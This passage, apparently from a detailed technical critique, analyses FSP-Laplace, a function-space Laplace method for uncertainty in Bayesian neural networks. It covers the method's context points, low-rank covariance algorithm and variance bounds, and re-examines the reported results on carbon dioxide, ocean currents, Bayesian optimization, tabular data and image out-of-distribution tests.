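| Posterior precision | 15, 0, 1 | 0, 26, 3 | 1, 3, 1 |

Inverting the posterior precision gives the variances in the third column below. The last column adds a context point at x = 6.

| Input | Weight prior, τ = 1 | Weight prior, τ = 0.01 | GP prior at −3, 0, 3 | GP prior at −3, 0, 3, 6 |
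|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| x = 3 | 2.08 | 101 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| x = 6 | 20.1 | 1,605 | 19.3 | 0.95 |

With three context points, the variance at x = 3 is exactly the prior variance of 1. The readings depend only on w₀ and w₁, and the function values at −3 and 0 determine both weights. Under the prior, the value at 3 is independent of the values at −3 and 0, so the readings provide no information about it. With a weight prior, the variance at 3 could be 2 or 101, depending on τ, whereas with the Gaussian process prior the user sets it directly.

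At x = 6 the variance is 19.3, close to what the weight prior with τ = 1 gives. The model has only three weights, so its values at the context points determine its value everywhere else:

f(6) = 2f(−3) − 5f(0) + 4f(3)

The prior variance at x = 6 is therefore 4 + 25 + 16 = 45, which the readings reduce to 19.3. If a user believes the function has variance 1 everywhere, this prior does not express that belief at x = 6. The mismatch also occurs between context points but is smaller there, with a prior variance of 3.2 at x = 2.

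A kernel with correlations helps somewhat. With an RBF kernel of length scale 3 and the same three context points, the variance is 0.62 at x = 3 and 9.0 at x = 6. The readings now also provide information about the value at 3, but the variance at 6 is still nine times the GP's prior variance.

Adding a context point at 6 reduces the variance there to 0.95. It also reduces the variance at 3 from 1 to 0.21, although a GP with independent values would keep it at 1. This happens because three weights can't produce four independent values. Before any data, the model's variances at the four context points add up to 3, the number of weights, instead of 4. A real network usually has many more weights than context points, but its features can still be nearly dependent, which has the same effect.

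### When a direction has no penalty

Too few context points can also make the variance too low. Suppose the only context points are −3 and 0. The weight w₂ affects neither the function's values at these points nor any of the readings, so its precision is zero in both the prior and the posterior. Zero precision means infinite variance, and Λ has no inverse. FSP-Laplace uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero, so the variance of w₂ becomes zero. The variance falls to 0.70 at x = 3 and to 2.4 at x = 6, because the approximate posterior now rules out a bend at 2.

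With the exact RKHS norm, this replacement would be harmless, because every unpenalized direction would leave the linearized function unchanged everywhere. With a finite set of context points, some unpenalized directions change the function away from those points. For one-dimensional regression, Cinquin and colleagues used a network with 2,701 weights and computed its covariance from 100 context points, so at least 2,601 directions in weight space have no variance.

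The pseudo-inverse also brings back some dependence on how the weights are scaled. For example, a straight line w₀ + w₁x with one context point at x = 1, where the prior variance is 1, has a prior variance of 4 at x = 3. Writing the same line as w₀ + 10w₁x raises the prior variance at x = 3 to 8.9, although the set of functions, the GP and the variance at the context point are unchanged. Rebalancing the weights of a ReLU network can similarly change the uncertainty away from the context points, even though it leaves the training penalty unchanged.

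### Algorithm 2

Like the full precision matrix of standard Laplace, Λ is too large to invert directly for most networks. Cinquin and colleagues compute a thin matrix S with SSᵀ ≈ Λ⁻¹ instead, in a procedure they call Algorithm 2. It needs only products of the large matrices with vectors. In the table, P is the number of weights and r the number of directions kept:

| Step | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
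| 1. Run the Lanczos algorithm on K | L with r columns, such that LLᵀ approximates K⁻¹ | About r products of K with a vector |
| 2. Multiply by the Jacobian | M = J(C)ᵀL, a P × r matrix | r backward passes over the context points |
| 3. Compute the singular value decomposition of M | r perpendicular weight directions U and their prior precisions D² | Proportional to Pr² |
| 4. Add the data | A = D² + UᵀGU, an r × r matrix | r directional derivatives per training example |
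| 5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A | r posterior directions and their precisions | Proportional to r³ |
| 6. Convert back to weights | S, a P × r matrix | Proportional to Pr² |
| 7. Drop directions with too much variance | The final S | Derivatives at the context points |

The Lanczos algorithm starts from one vector and repeatedly multiplies by K, finding the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues first. The starting vector is the change in the network's outputs at the context points when every weight increases by the same small amount. A backward pass then turns each column of L into a column of M.

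The singular value decomposition in step 3 factors M as UDVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and D is diagonal. The prior precision is approximately MMᵀ, which equals UD²Uᵀ. In step 4, a directional derivative measures how fast the network's output changes as the weights move along a column of U. The method requires these derivatives for every training example, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, but the remaining eigenvalue problem involves only an r × r matrix.

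With a million weights and r = 500, S takes up about 2 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 4 terabytes for Λ. The kernel matrix K would take up 2.5 gigabytes per network output for 25,000 context points, so the procedure computes products with K without storing it. Cinquin and colleagues ran all their models on a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

Given S, the variance at a new input x is the sum of the squared entries of J(x)S, and computing J(x)S requires r directional derivatives. A sample of the weights is w* plus S times a vector of r independent standard normal numbers.

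The low-rank form can also be faster than standard Laplace. Cinquin and colleagues tested both in Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of a function that is impractical to evaluate many times. It fits a model to the evaluations so far and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next point to evaluate, so the covariance has to be recomputed repeatedly. The full and Kronecker-factored covariances for standard Laplace were often prohibitively slow to compute, so Cinquin and colleagues used the diagonal one on four of the six tasks. This makes standard Laplace a weaker baseline on those tasks, since a diagonal covariance discards all correlations between weights.

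### What the low-rank approximation leaves out

A small r is enough when the eigenvalues of K fall quickly, which depends on the kernel. For three points at −1, 0 and 1 and a length scale of 3, the eigenvalues are:

| Kernel | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 2.80 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Matérn with ν = 1/2 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Each eigenvalue of K is the prior variance of one pattern of function values. Here, the smallest is the variance of a zigzag in which the middle value moves in the opposite direction to the outer two. Setting this variance to zero changes K very little under the RBF kernel, because zigzags are so improbable there, but removes 7% of the total variance under the Matérn kernel.

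Steps 4 to 6 keep only the part of Λ that lies within the r directions in U. In the remaining directions, the approximate prior contributes no precision, but the training data may contribute some. Cinquin and colleagues call this remainder negligible and measure its size relative to the whole matrix, using the square root of the sum of squared entries:

| Kernel | One-dimensional regression | Two-dimensional classification |
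|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Matérn with ν = 1/2 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻² |

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare precisions, while predictions depend on the variance, which is large in directions with little precision. In the three-weight model with context points at −3 and 0, the neglected term is exactly zero because neither the prior nor the data constrain w₂. But leaving out that direction reduces the variance at x = 6 to 2.4, compared with 19.3 in the model with a context point at 3.

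The size of the whole matrix also depends mostly on its largest eigenvalues, and K⁻¹ can have very large ones under a smooth kernel. In the three-point example, the largest eigenvalue of K⁻¹ is 253 for the RBF kernel and 4.7 for the Matérn kernel. A smooth kernel can therefore make the ratio small just by making the denominator large, which may partly explain why the RBF ratios are lower.

The approximation also drops the terms of Λ that link the r directions to the rest. Cinquin and colleagues write Λ as the sum of one part inside the r directions and one outside, which is exact only if the GGN doesn't mix the two. Each linking term can be as large as the square root of the reported ratio, which is at most 0.0003 in the first case and 0.11 in the last.

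### Why tiny eigenvalues make the variance explode

Training usually uses single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. If the largest eigenvalue of A is 10,000, rounding errors are about 0.001, so an eigenvalue that should be zero may come out as 0.001. The pseudo-inverse then inverts this eigenvalue and gives the corresponding direction a variance of 1,000 instead of 0.

Cinquin and colleagues found it difficult to tell such eigenvalues from real ones that happen to be small, so they use a bound on the variance. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the posterior precision is the prior precision plus the GGN. The GGN can't be negative in any direction, so, as Weber and colleagues explain, the posterior variance at an input can't exceed the prior variance there. Cinquin and colleagues sort the posterior directions by precision and drop them one at a time, starting with the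 lowest, until the variance at every context point x is at most k(x, x). Wizgall and colleagues kept this rule when they applied FSP-Laplace to the last layer of a network.

The rule removes excessively large variances, but it can also remove correct ones. Where the data provide no information, the posterior variance should equal the prior variance, so the correct value is exactly at the limit. In the three-weight model, the variance at x = 3 and the limit are both 1. If a rounding error raised the variance to 1.0000001, a strict version of the rule would drop the direction with the most variance. The variance would then fall to 0.43 at x = 3 and from 19.3 to 1.7 at x = 6. A small tolerance would prevent this particular failure.

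The low-rank approximation can also push the variance over the limit without any rounding error. For example, suppose two context points have prior variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the network's Jacobians at these points are (1, 0) and (0, 3). With the full K, both outputs have a prior variance of 1. If Lanczos keeps only the largest eigenvalue of K, the variances become 0.04 and 3.1. The rule would then drop the only direction left, and the model would have no epistemic uncertainty. Keeping more directions should reduce this loss, but a variance above the limit doesn't necessarily come from a direction that should have zero variance.

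The limit applies only at the context points, so it wouldn't affect the variance of 19.3 at x = 6 in the three-weight model with context points at −3, 0 and 3.

### How many context points, and where

Training draws new context points at every step, but the covariance calculation uses one fixed set, which must be large enough to represent the prior by itself. Cinquin and colleagues chose these sets for the covariance:

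| Task | Input variables | Context points | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine curve | 1 | 100 | Regular grid |
| Two crescent-shaped classes | 2 | 100 | Regular grid from −3.75 to 3.75 in both directions |
| Carbon dioxide over time | 1 | 100 | Regular grid |
| Ocean currents | 2 | 96 | Regular grid |
| Bayesian optimization | Varies by task | 10,000 | Latin hypercube |
| Images of digits or clothing | 784 | 25,000 | Halton sequence |

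A grid with ten values per variable needs 100 points for two variables and a million for six, so grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. A Latin hypercube with n points divides the range of each variable into n intervals and puts exactly one point in each. A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills a box more evenly than random draws do. With one variable, it starts with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8.

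Neither method can cover the space of images thoroughly. Splitting the range of each of 784 pixels into a dark and a bright half creates 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, and 25,000 points could fill every cell for at most 14 pixels. Points from such a sequence also look like static rather than photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two random images are typically about 11 units apart. If the length scale is much shorter than that, K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are then nearly equal instead of falling quickly, so the argument for a small r fails.

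If the functions are smooth, the prior's influence extends somewhat beyond the context points. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* similarly describes its own prior as giving high uncertainty where the context distribution has support and, given smoothness, in nearby regions. Weber and colleagues warn that uncertainty can be badly calibrated in regions the context points don't cover.

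Adding context points doesn't always help. Under an RBF kernel, closely spaced context points penalize a kink so heavily that they leave it almost no variance. For example, with the model w max(0, x), an RBF kernel with amplitude and length scale 1, and context points at −h, 0 and h, the prior variance of w is 0.55 for h = 1, 0.02 for h = 0.1 and 0.0002 for h = 0.01. The model's output at x = 1 is w, so closely spaced points give it a variance near 0, while the GP gives it a variance of 1. This is another reason to prefer tanh networks under smooth kernels.

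### Tests with few context points and rough kernels

Cinquin and colleagues tested how few context points are enough for the noisy sine curve and the two crescents. For the sine curve, the training inputs lay between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. In the smallest tests, they used three or five context points, drawn at random during training and from a Halton sequence when computing the covariance. They report that the uncertainty estimates were still useful but no longer reflected the prior accurately. In the two-crescents classification task, the mean still returned to the prior mean of zero away from the data.

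The evidence for "useful" consists of plots, with no quantitative measure. With three context points and one output, the covariance has rank at most three, so every sampled function is the trained function plus a combination of three fixed functions. This can be enough to widen the error bars in a gap in the data, but not to produce samples as varied as a GP's.

Rough priors need more context points than smooth ones because known values constrain the function between them less. If the function values are known at two context points half a length scale apart, a GP with prior variance 1 has a remaining variance halfway between them of 0.002 under an RBF kernel and 0.24 under a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. Points at this spacing therefore capture nearly everything the smooth prior implies, but under the rough prior they leave about a quarter of the variance at the midpoint to be determined by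 the network's features.

With enough context points, FSP-Laplace reproduced both smooth and rough priors. On the two crescents, the same network architecture produced a smooth class boundary with an RBF kernel and a jagged one with the Matérn kernel. Cinquin and colleagues judged that FVI matched the specified priors less well, especially the rough ones. They gave FVI 100 new random context points at every training step, so a shortage of points is unlikely to be the reason.

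### The implementation in laplax

The Python package laplax offers both standard Laplace and FSP-Laplace. It builds on JAX, a numerical computing library with automatic differentiation, and works with networks written in the JAX libraries Equinox and Flax. Like Algorithm 2, it represents curvature matrices by their products with vectors. For standard Laplace, the user supplies a trained network and gets a function that returns the posterior for any value of τ. For FSP-Laplace, the user also chooses a kernel and context points and must first train the network with the RKHS penalty. Weber and colleagues note that it sometimes makes sense to use the current training batch as the context points during this training. This avoids extra network evaluations but enforces the prior only where there are data.

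To demonstrate the package, they repeated the sine-curve experiment with a tanh network and compared standard Laplace with FSP-Laplace under a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2) and under a periodic kernel. They concluded that the periodic prior gave better predictions, but the comparison is only visual, because their table of log-likelihoods covers only versions of standard Laplace. The data also came from a periodic function, so the periodic kernel was the right choice by construction.

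## Results on tasks where prior knowledge is available

Cinquin and colleagues tested FSP-Laplace on synthetic data, on two scientific datasets with kernels designed for them, and on tasks without such kernels. It predicted much better than standard Laplace on both scientific datasets. On the other tasks the gains were smaller, and a plain MAP network often scored higher.

### Synthetic data

In the sine-curve test, the observations lie between −1 and 1, with a gap from −0.5 to 0.5, so the prior has to determine the function in the gap and outside that range. Cinquin and colleagues used the same network throughout, with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, and changed only the prior's kernel. The sampled functions were periodic under a periodic kernel, jagged under a rough Matérn kernel, and varied faster or slower with the length scale of an RBF kernel. When the observations were very noisy,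 the GP penalty kept the network from fitting the noise. In the two-moons task, the variance increased away from the data.

Standard Laplace stayed confident beyond the data in the two-crescents task, perhaps partly because Cinquin and colleagues fixed τ at 1 in both synthetic tests. A smaller τ would have widened the error bars, but changing τ only rescales the implied kernel, so it could not have made the sampled functions periodic. The paper reports both tests with plots but no scores.

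### How the score treats epistemic uncertainty

The results on real data depend on a detail of the expected log-likelihood. Suppose the model predicts a function value with mean m and epistemic variance v, and the noise variance is σ². If one takes the logarithm before averaging over the posterior, a reading y contributes

−½ log(2πσ²) − ((y − m)² + v) / (2σ²)

If one takes it afterwards, the contribution is

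−½ log(2π(σ² + v)) − (y − m)² / (2(σ² + v))

For a prediction that is off by 1 when σ is 0.1, both formulas give −48.6 if v is zero. If v is 1, which is about right for an error of that size, the first formula gives −98.6 and the second gives −1.4. The first formula therefore penalizes epistemic uncertainty even when it is justified, and only a larger noise variance can prevent it from heavily penalizing a large error.

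Cinquin and colleagues describe their score as an expectation over posterior samples, which suggests the first formula, but they don't write the formula out. They also don't say whether they summed or averaged the scores over the test points for the two scientific datasets.

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Cinquin and colleagues used monthly averages of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, covering 1974 to 2024. The concentration rises steadily and also follows a yearly cycle. They trained the models on the first 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, so the models had to extrapolate about 15 years, starting in 2009.

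The prior came from Rasmussen and Williams, who built a kernel for this series by adding terms for a smooth long-term trend, a yearly cycle that can slowly change shape, and medium-term irregularities. The GP, FVI and FSP-Laplace all used this kernel. All the networks, including the one for standard Laplace, received the sine and cosine of the time of year as extra inputs. Standard Laplace thus had some of the same prior knowledge, and Cinquin and colleagues tuned its prior precision by marginal likelihood, so it was a reasonable baseline.

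| Method | Mean squared error | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | −6,015 |
| Standard Laplace | 28.3 | −16,140 |
| GP | 35.7 | −2,124 |
| FVI | 38.4 | −13,595 |

If the errors are in parts per million, FSP-Laplace was typically off by about 3 and the GP by about 6. The GP had the same kernel, so prior knowledge alone can't explain FSP-Laplace's advantage. A GP's mean returns toward the prior mean away from the data, which hurts its predictions for a series that keeps rising. The network's features probably helped it continue the trend. The improvement comes entirely from training under the GP penalty, since the Laplace step doesn't change the mean prediction.

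The GP nevertheless has the best log-likelihood. Cinquin and colleagues explain that all the networks underestimated the noise scale. A network that follows the training readings closely tends to have a small fitted noise scale, so errors in its extrapolation greatly reduce the log-likelihood. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, for example, an error of 3 lowers it by 50.

The table shows roughly how much too small the variances were. FSP-Laplace's squared error is a quarter of the GP's, but its score is 2.8 times as negative. If each method's variance were constant, these numbers would imply that FSP-Laplace's was about a tenth of the GP's. The same calculation gives about a tenth for standard Laplace. FSP-Laplace therefore scored better than standard Laplace because its predictions were closer to the readings, and there is no sign that its error bars were more realistic.

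The kernel may also have had a limited effect on the error bars, because Cinquin and colleagues computed the covariance from 100 evenly spaced context points. If these cover all 50 years, there are only two per year, barely enough to represent a yearly cycle. The seasonal part of the uncertainty then depends largely on the extra sine and cosine inputs.

### Ocean currents

The second scientific task is to map surface currents in the Gulf of Mexico from a few drifting buoys. Cinquin and colleagues followed *Gaussian Processes for Vector Fields and Ocean Current Modelling*, a tutorial for the Python GP library GPJax. The training data are 20 simulated buoy measurements, each with an eastward and a northward velocity. The test data are average velocities from real buoys in the 544 cells of a 34-by-16 grid.

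The simplest prior uses a separate GP for each velocity component. In *Gaussian processes at the Helm(holtz)* (2023), Renato Berlinghieri and colleagues showed that standard kernels applied directly to the velocities can predict currents poorly because some of their assumptions are physically unrealistic. They instead used the Helmholtz decomposition, which writes the velocity field in terms of two scalar functions, a potential Φ and a stream function Ψ:

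eastward velocity = ∂Φ/∂x₁ + ∂Ψ/∂x₂

northward velocity = ∂Φ/∂x₂ − ∂Ψ/∂x₁

The coordinates x₁ and x₂ point east and north. The potential Φ describes water that spreads out or converges, and the stream function Ψ describes water that circulates. For example, Ψ = −(x₁² + x₂²)/2 gives the velocity (−x₂, x₁), a counterclockwise eddy. If Φ and Ψ have independent GP priors, the velocity field is also a GP, and a measurement of one velocity component provides information about the other nearby.

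In GPJax's comparison, this prior raised the total log-likelihood of the 1,088 velocity components in the test data from −730 to 281, or from −0.67 to 0.26 per component.

Cinquin and colleagues applied the decomposition to the GP kernel and to the networks, giving each network one subnetwork for Φ and one for Ψ. Standard Laplace therefore had the same physical structure but not the GP's assumptions about amplitude and length scale. The last column below shows the highest log-likelihood possible with a constant predictive variance, given each squared error. These values are correct only if the reported scores are averages per velocity component and in the same units as the errors.

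| Method | Mean squared error | Expected log-likelihood | Best score with a constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.0131 | −0.51 | 0.75 |
| FSP-Laplace | 0.0169 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| FVI | 0.0184 | −35.3 | 0.58 |
| Standard Laplace | 0.0320 | −126,845 | 0.30 |

FVI's squared error is only 9% higher than FSP-Laplace's, so nearly all of the difference between their scores comes from their uncertainty estimates. Cinquin and colleagues report that FVI strongly underestimated the variance. Of the three network methods, only FSP-Laplace seems to have produced a sensible variance with so little data.

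FSP-Laplace's lead over the GP is less certain. GPJax's GP, which used the same measurements and type of kernel, scored 0.26 per component, or 0.52 per location, while the GP in the table scored −0.51. The similar size and opposite sign may be a coincidence, and the scores aren't strictly comparable because Cinquin and colleagues standardized the data. Still, since the GP's score may vary this much between implementations, the lead is weak evidence that FSP-Laplace gives better uncertainty estimates than a GP, especially because the GP made the more accurate predictions.

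### How much the fixed prior scale could explain

For ocean currents, Cinquin and colleagues gave every weight in the standard Laplace baseline a prior standard deviation of 1 (τ = 1), without tuning it. The baseline's squared error is about twice that of FSP-Laplace, which can't account for its score of −126,845. The rest must come from its variances. With a well-chosen constant variance, the same predictions could have scored 0.30, slightly above FSP-Laplace's actual score.

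The effect a different τ would have had on the result depends on which formula they used for the score. If they took the logarithm after averaging, the total variance must have been around 10⁻⁷. This seems very unlikely with τ = 1, because 20 measurements of two components can reduce the variance in at most 40 directions, and the network has about 21,000 weights.

The score is easier to explain if Cinquin and colleagues took the logarithm first, so that a large epistemic variance lowered the model's score. If v was 1 on average, the noise standard deviation would have been about 0.002. Increasing τ could have removed almost all of v, but the squared error alone would still have given a score of about −3,900. In this example, the untuned prior accounts for 97% of the gap, but standard Laplace would still be far behind with a tuned prior unless the noise scale were tuned too. Cinquin and colleagues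 don't state how they set the noise scale for this task.

Weber and colleagues show how much the noise scale can matter for standard Laplace. On their sine-curve data, they tuned the hyperparameters to minimize the negative log-likelihood. Tuning only τ, by grid search, gave 1.44 with a full covariance and 1.28 with a last-layer approximation. Tuning τ and the noise together, by gradient descent, lowered these to 0.51 and 0.45. When they tuned by marginal likelihood instead, including the noise improved the last-layer score from 1.53 to 0.48 but worsened the full-covariance score from 0.85 to 0.90.

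The ocean-current result shows that FSP-Laplace can work well with 20 measurements and a GP prior suited to the problem, while standard Laplace can fail badly with default settings. It doesn't show how a tuned standard Laplace would compare. Tuning standard Laplace after training could widen or narrow its error bars but would leave its squared error at 0.0320, so FSP-Laplace's advantage in accuracy is more certain than its advantage in uncertainty estimates.

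Weber and colleagues expect FSP-Laplace to be useful in scientific machine learning because researchers there often know a lot about boundary conditions and the domain. But the field still uses Gaussian weight priors. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) applies the Laplace approximation with such a prior to neural operators, which are networks that learn to map one function to another, such as the inputs of a differential equation to its solution.

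*NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates* (2026) also starts from linearized Laplace and converts the weight uncertainty into uncertainty about functions. For each direction of the posterior, it compares the function's first- and second-order responses to a parameter change. The linearization is unreliable in directions where the second-order response is relatively large. This check would be useful for FSP-Laplace too. The study also compares the linearized posterior with refits of the full nonlinear model to perturbed data.

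### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization tests whether the uncertainty helps decide where to evaluate a function next. Cinquin and colleagues adapted six tasks from a study by Yucen Lily Li, Tim Rudner and Andrew Gordon Wilson, changed the number of input variables, and ran each task five times. The GP and FSP-Laplace used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. For FSP-Laplace, they chose the kernel's parameters by marginal likelihood, so the prior encoded little beyond moderate smoothness.

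On the tasks with few input variables, FSP-Laplace found better values than standard Laplace, and did so faster. Its results were mostly similar to the GP's, but clearly better on a task based on a partial differential equation. On tasks with more input variables, it performed about as well as standard Laplace and the GP. Cinquin and colleagues present these results as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

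Cinquin and colleagues tuned the prior precision of standard Laplace in these tests. They used KFAC for its covariance on the differential-equation task and on Branin, a standard test function with two input variables, and a diagonal covariance on all other tasks. The diagonal covariance therefore can't explain any gain on those two tasks, but it may have made FSP-Laplace look better on the high-dimensional tasks, where FSP-Laplace only matched standard Laplace.

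Weaker results in high dimensions are to be expected because the method enforces its prior at a limited number of context points, 400 per training step. With two input variables, 400 points are enough for a 20 by 20 grid, but with ten variables they allow fewer than two values per variable. The points are then usually too far apart for the penalty to encourage smoothness.

### Tabular data

The 11 tabular datasets come from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and cover subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. Cinquin and colleagues had no specific prior knowledge about them, so they chose the type of kernel by its score on validation data. They split each dataset into five parts and used each part once for testing. The test inputs therefore resemble the training inputs, and the scores are little evidence of how the method handles gaps in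 the data.

On each dataset, the method with the best score received rank 1, as did every method whose error bar overlapped with that score. The same procedure was then repeated for the remaining methods. The sparse GP in the table approximates the exact GP by summarizing the data with a small set of inducing points. Exact GP results are available for only five datasets.

| Method | Mean rank | Datasets on which FSP-Laplace had a higher average score |
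|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 1.36 | 4 of 11 |
| FSP-Laplace | 1.64 | – |
| FVI | 1.64 | 5 of 11 |
| Sparse GP | 2.45 | 9 of 11 |
| GP | 2.60 | 4 of 5 |
| Standard Laplace | 2.73 | 9 of 11 |

The difference between FSP-Laplace and the MAP network varies widely across datasets. On the Denmark dataset, FSP-Laplace scored −0.36 and the MAP network −0.69, but on the yacht dataset FSP-Laplace scored 0.18 and the MAP network 1.64. FSP-Laplace beat standard Laplace fairly consistently, though often by less than 0.1.

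The MAP network may have ranked first because of how the predictions were scored, rather than because epistemic uncertainty made them worse. In regression, standard Laplace has the same mean prediction as the MAP network it starts from. If the two also share a noise scale and the score takes the logarithm before averaging, any epistemic variance lowers the score, whether it is accurate or not. Consistent with this, the MAP network scored higher than standard Laplace on ten of the 11 datasets. Under this score, FSP-Laplace could also beat standard Laplace just by adding less variance, so the ranking can't establish which method estimates epistemic uncertainty better.

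## Results on detecting out-of-distribution inputs

FSP-Laplace separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution images almost perfectly when its context points for training came from a third image dataset. With random context points it did no better than standard Laplace, and on tabular data the two methods were about equal. The large gain on images therefore depends on the extra images, and probably comes more from their effect on the trained network than from a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

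### Digits and clothing

Cinquin and colleagues used two datasets of small grayscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They trained a convolutional network on one dataset, then mixed that dataset's test images with those of the other. Each test set contains 10,000 images, so guessing would be right half the time. They computed an entropy score for each image from ten posterior samples, then fitted a threshold to separate the two datasets. Fitting the threshold requires examples already labeled as OOD, which people deploying a classifier usually don't have.

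For FSP-Laplace and FVI, the context points in training were either random pixel values or images from Kuzushiji-MNIST (KMNIST), a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. The share of correctly labeled images, averaged over five training runs, was:

| Method | Context points in training | Trained on digits, clothing as OOD | Trained on clothing, digits as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
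| FSP-Laplace | KMNIST | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| FSP-Laplace | Random pixels | 0.895 | 0.797 |
| FVI | KMNIST | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| FVI | Random pixels | 0.894 | 0.925 |
| Standard Laplace | – | 0.907 | 0.801 |
| MAP network | – | 0.889 | 0.794 |
| Sparse GP | – | 0.904 | 0.938 |

For the network trained on clothing, FSP-Laplace with KMNIST mislabeled about 120 of the 20,000 images, while standard Laplace mislabeled almost 4,000. Using KMNIST images instead of random pixels barely affected performance on ordinary test images. Accuracy stayed the same, and the expected log-likelihood changed from −0.037 to −0.043 on digits and from −0.259 to −0.255 on clothing. Cinquin and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by validation log-likelihood, so they didn't tune the method to the OOD test.

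With random pixels, however, FSP-Laplace scored within 0.006 of the MAP network on both tests, even though the MAP network has no posterior. In this setting, neither training under a GP prior nor computing the covariance under it led to a measurable improvement.

Random context points may still be useful. FVI also used them and reached 0.925 on the network trained on clothing, with the same accuracy on ordinary clothing images as FSP-Laplace. The sparse GP reached 0.938 without any context points, perhaps because its kernel compares pixels directly and thin strokes on a black background differ a lot from a coat that fills the frame. But it classified only 85% of the ordinary clothing images correctly, compared with 91% for FSP-Laplace.

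Using KMNIST images as context points left FVI's OOD detection accuracy on digits almost unchanged and reduced its classification accuracy from 97.6% to 94.3%. KMNIST's Japanese characters resemble digits, so pulling predictions for the characters toward the prior may also have made predictions for the digits worse. FSP-Laplace classified 98.9% of the digits correctly with either kind of context point.

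### The trained network or the posterior spread

At each context point, the RKHS penalty pulls the network's ten logits toward the prior mean. If that mean is zero, as in the two-crescents test, it corresponds to a probability of 0.1 for every class. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the context images are uncorrelated under the kernel. A logit of 7 for one class and 0 for the others gives that class a probability of 0.99 but adds 24.5 to the training objective for a single image, while ten logits of zero add nothing. The context images have no labels, so nothing in the data term directly opposes this pull.

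Training on KMNIST therefore teaches the network to give high-entropy predictions for handwritten characters. When the network classifies clothing, the OOD images are handwritten digits, which look much like those characters, so the increase from 0.797 to 0.994 is not very surprising. The other test is better evidence that the effect carries over to new kinds of images, because its OOD images are clothing, which doesn't look like handwriting, and accuracy still rose from 0.895 to 0.977.

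The KMNIST images don't enter the covariance calculation directly, since its context points came from a Halton sequence. The two versions of FSP-Laplace thus seem to differ only in how the network was trained. The gain could still come partly from the posterior spread, since different weights change the Jacobian and hence the covariance.

The results for standard Laplace suggest that the spread contributed little. Standard Laplace also adds a posterior to a trained network, and its OOD accuracy was only 0.018 and 0.007 above that of the MAP network. The standard errors of the individual results were between 0.009 and 0.016, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

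Computing the entropy from the network trained with KMNIST, without drawing posterior samples, would show whether the Laplace step is necessary for this task. The step would be unnecessary if accuracy stayed near 0.977 and 0.994. This ablation requires no further training, but the paper doesn't include it.

### What the entropy score measures

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the mutual information, which reflects disagreement between the samples, plus the average entropy of the samples, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if two sampled networks both give each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one network gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the total is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it is mutual information.

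Cinquin and colleagues describe their score as the mean entropy of the predictive distribution with respect to ten posterior samples. Taken literally, this is the average entropy of the samples' predictions, which ignores disagreement between them and so measures only aleatoric uncertainty. They may instead have meant the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Neither score isolates epistemic uncertainty, although they present the experiment as a test of it.

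The distribution of the scores is consistent with the trained network being responsible. For FSP-Laplace, the entropy of ordinary test images was concentrated near zero, and that of OOD images near the maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The average of the entropies of ten sampled networks can be close to the maximum only if nearly every network gives all ten classes similar probabilities. If the score was this average, as literally described, the sampled networks therefore agreed on the OOD images. More posterior spread would have made individual samples more confident and so lowered the scores of these images. If the score was instead the entropy of the averaged prediction, strong disagreement between the networks could also explain the high values.

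### Context images as outlier data

Outlier exposure, an established way to improve OOD detection, trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to a separate set of outlier images. The KMNIST images have almost the same effect in FSP-Laplace. Only FVI was also given these images, so FSP-Laplace differs from standard Laplace, the MAP network and the sparse GP in the data it used as well as in method.

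Cinquin and colleagues respond in a parenthetical remark that FSP-Laplace makes no assumption about whether context points are in or out of distribution. This is true of the algorithm. It would apply the same pull toward the prior at a context point close to labeled training images, but the labels would outweigh it. In this experiment, though, every KMNIST image was outside the training distribution and no labels counteracted the pull, so the algorithm benefited from the images without having to identify them as outliers.

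The choice of KMNIST follows earlier work on function-space inference. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* uses KMNIST as the context dataset for FashionMNIST, and CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 other classes, for CIFAR-10. It describes the context distribution as a way to bring task information into training, and suggests that any unlabeled data related to the task can serve as context. Its other context distribution consists of single-color images based on the training data, so it needs no second dataset.

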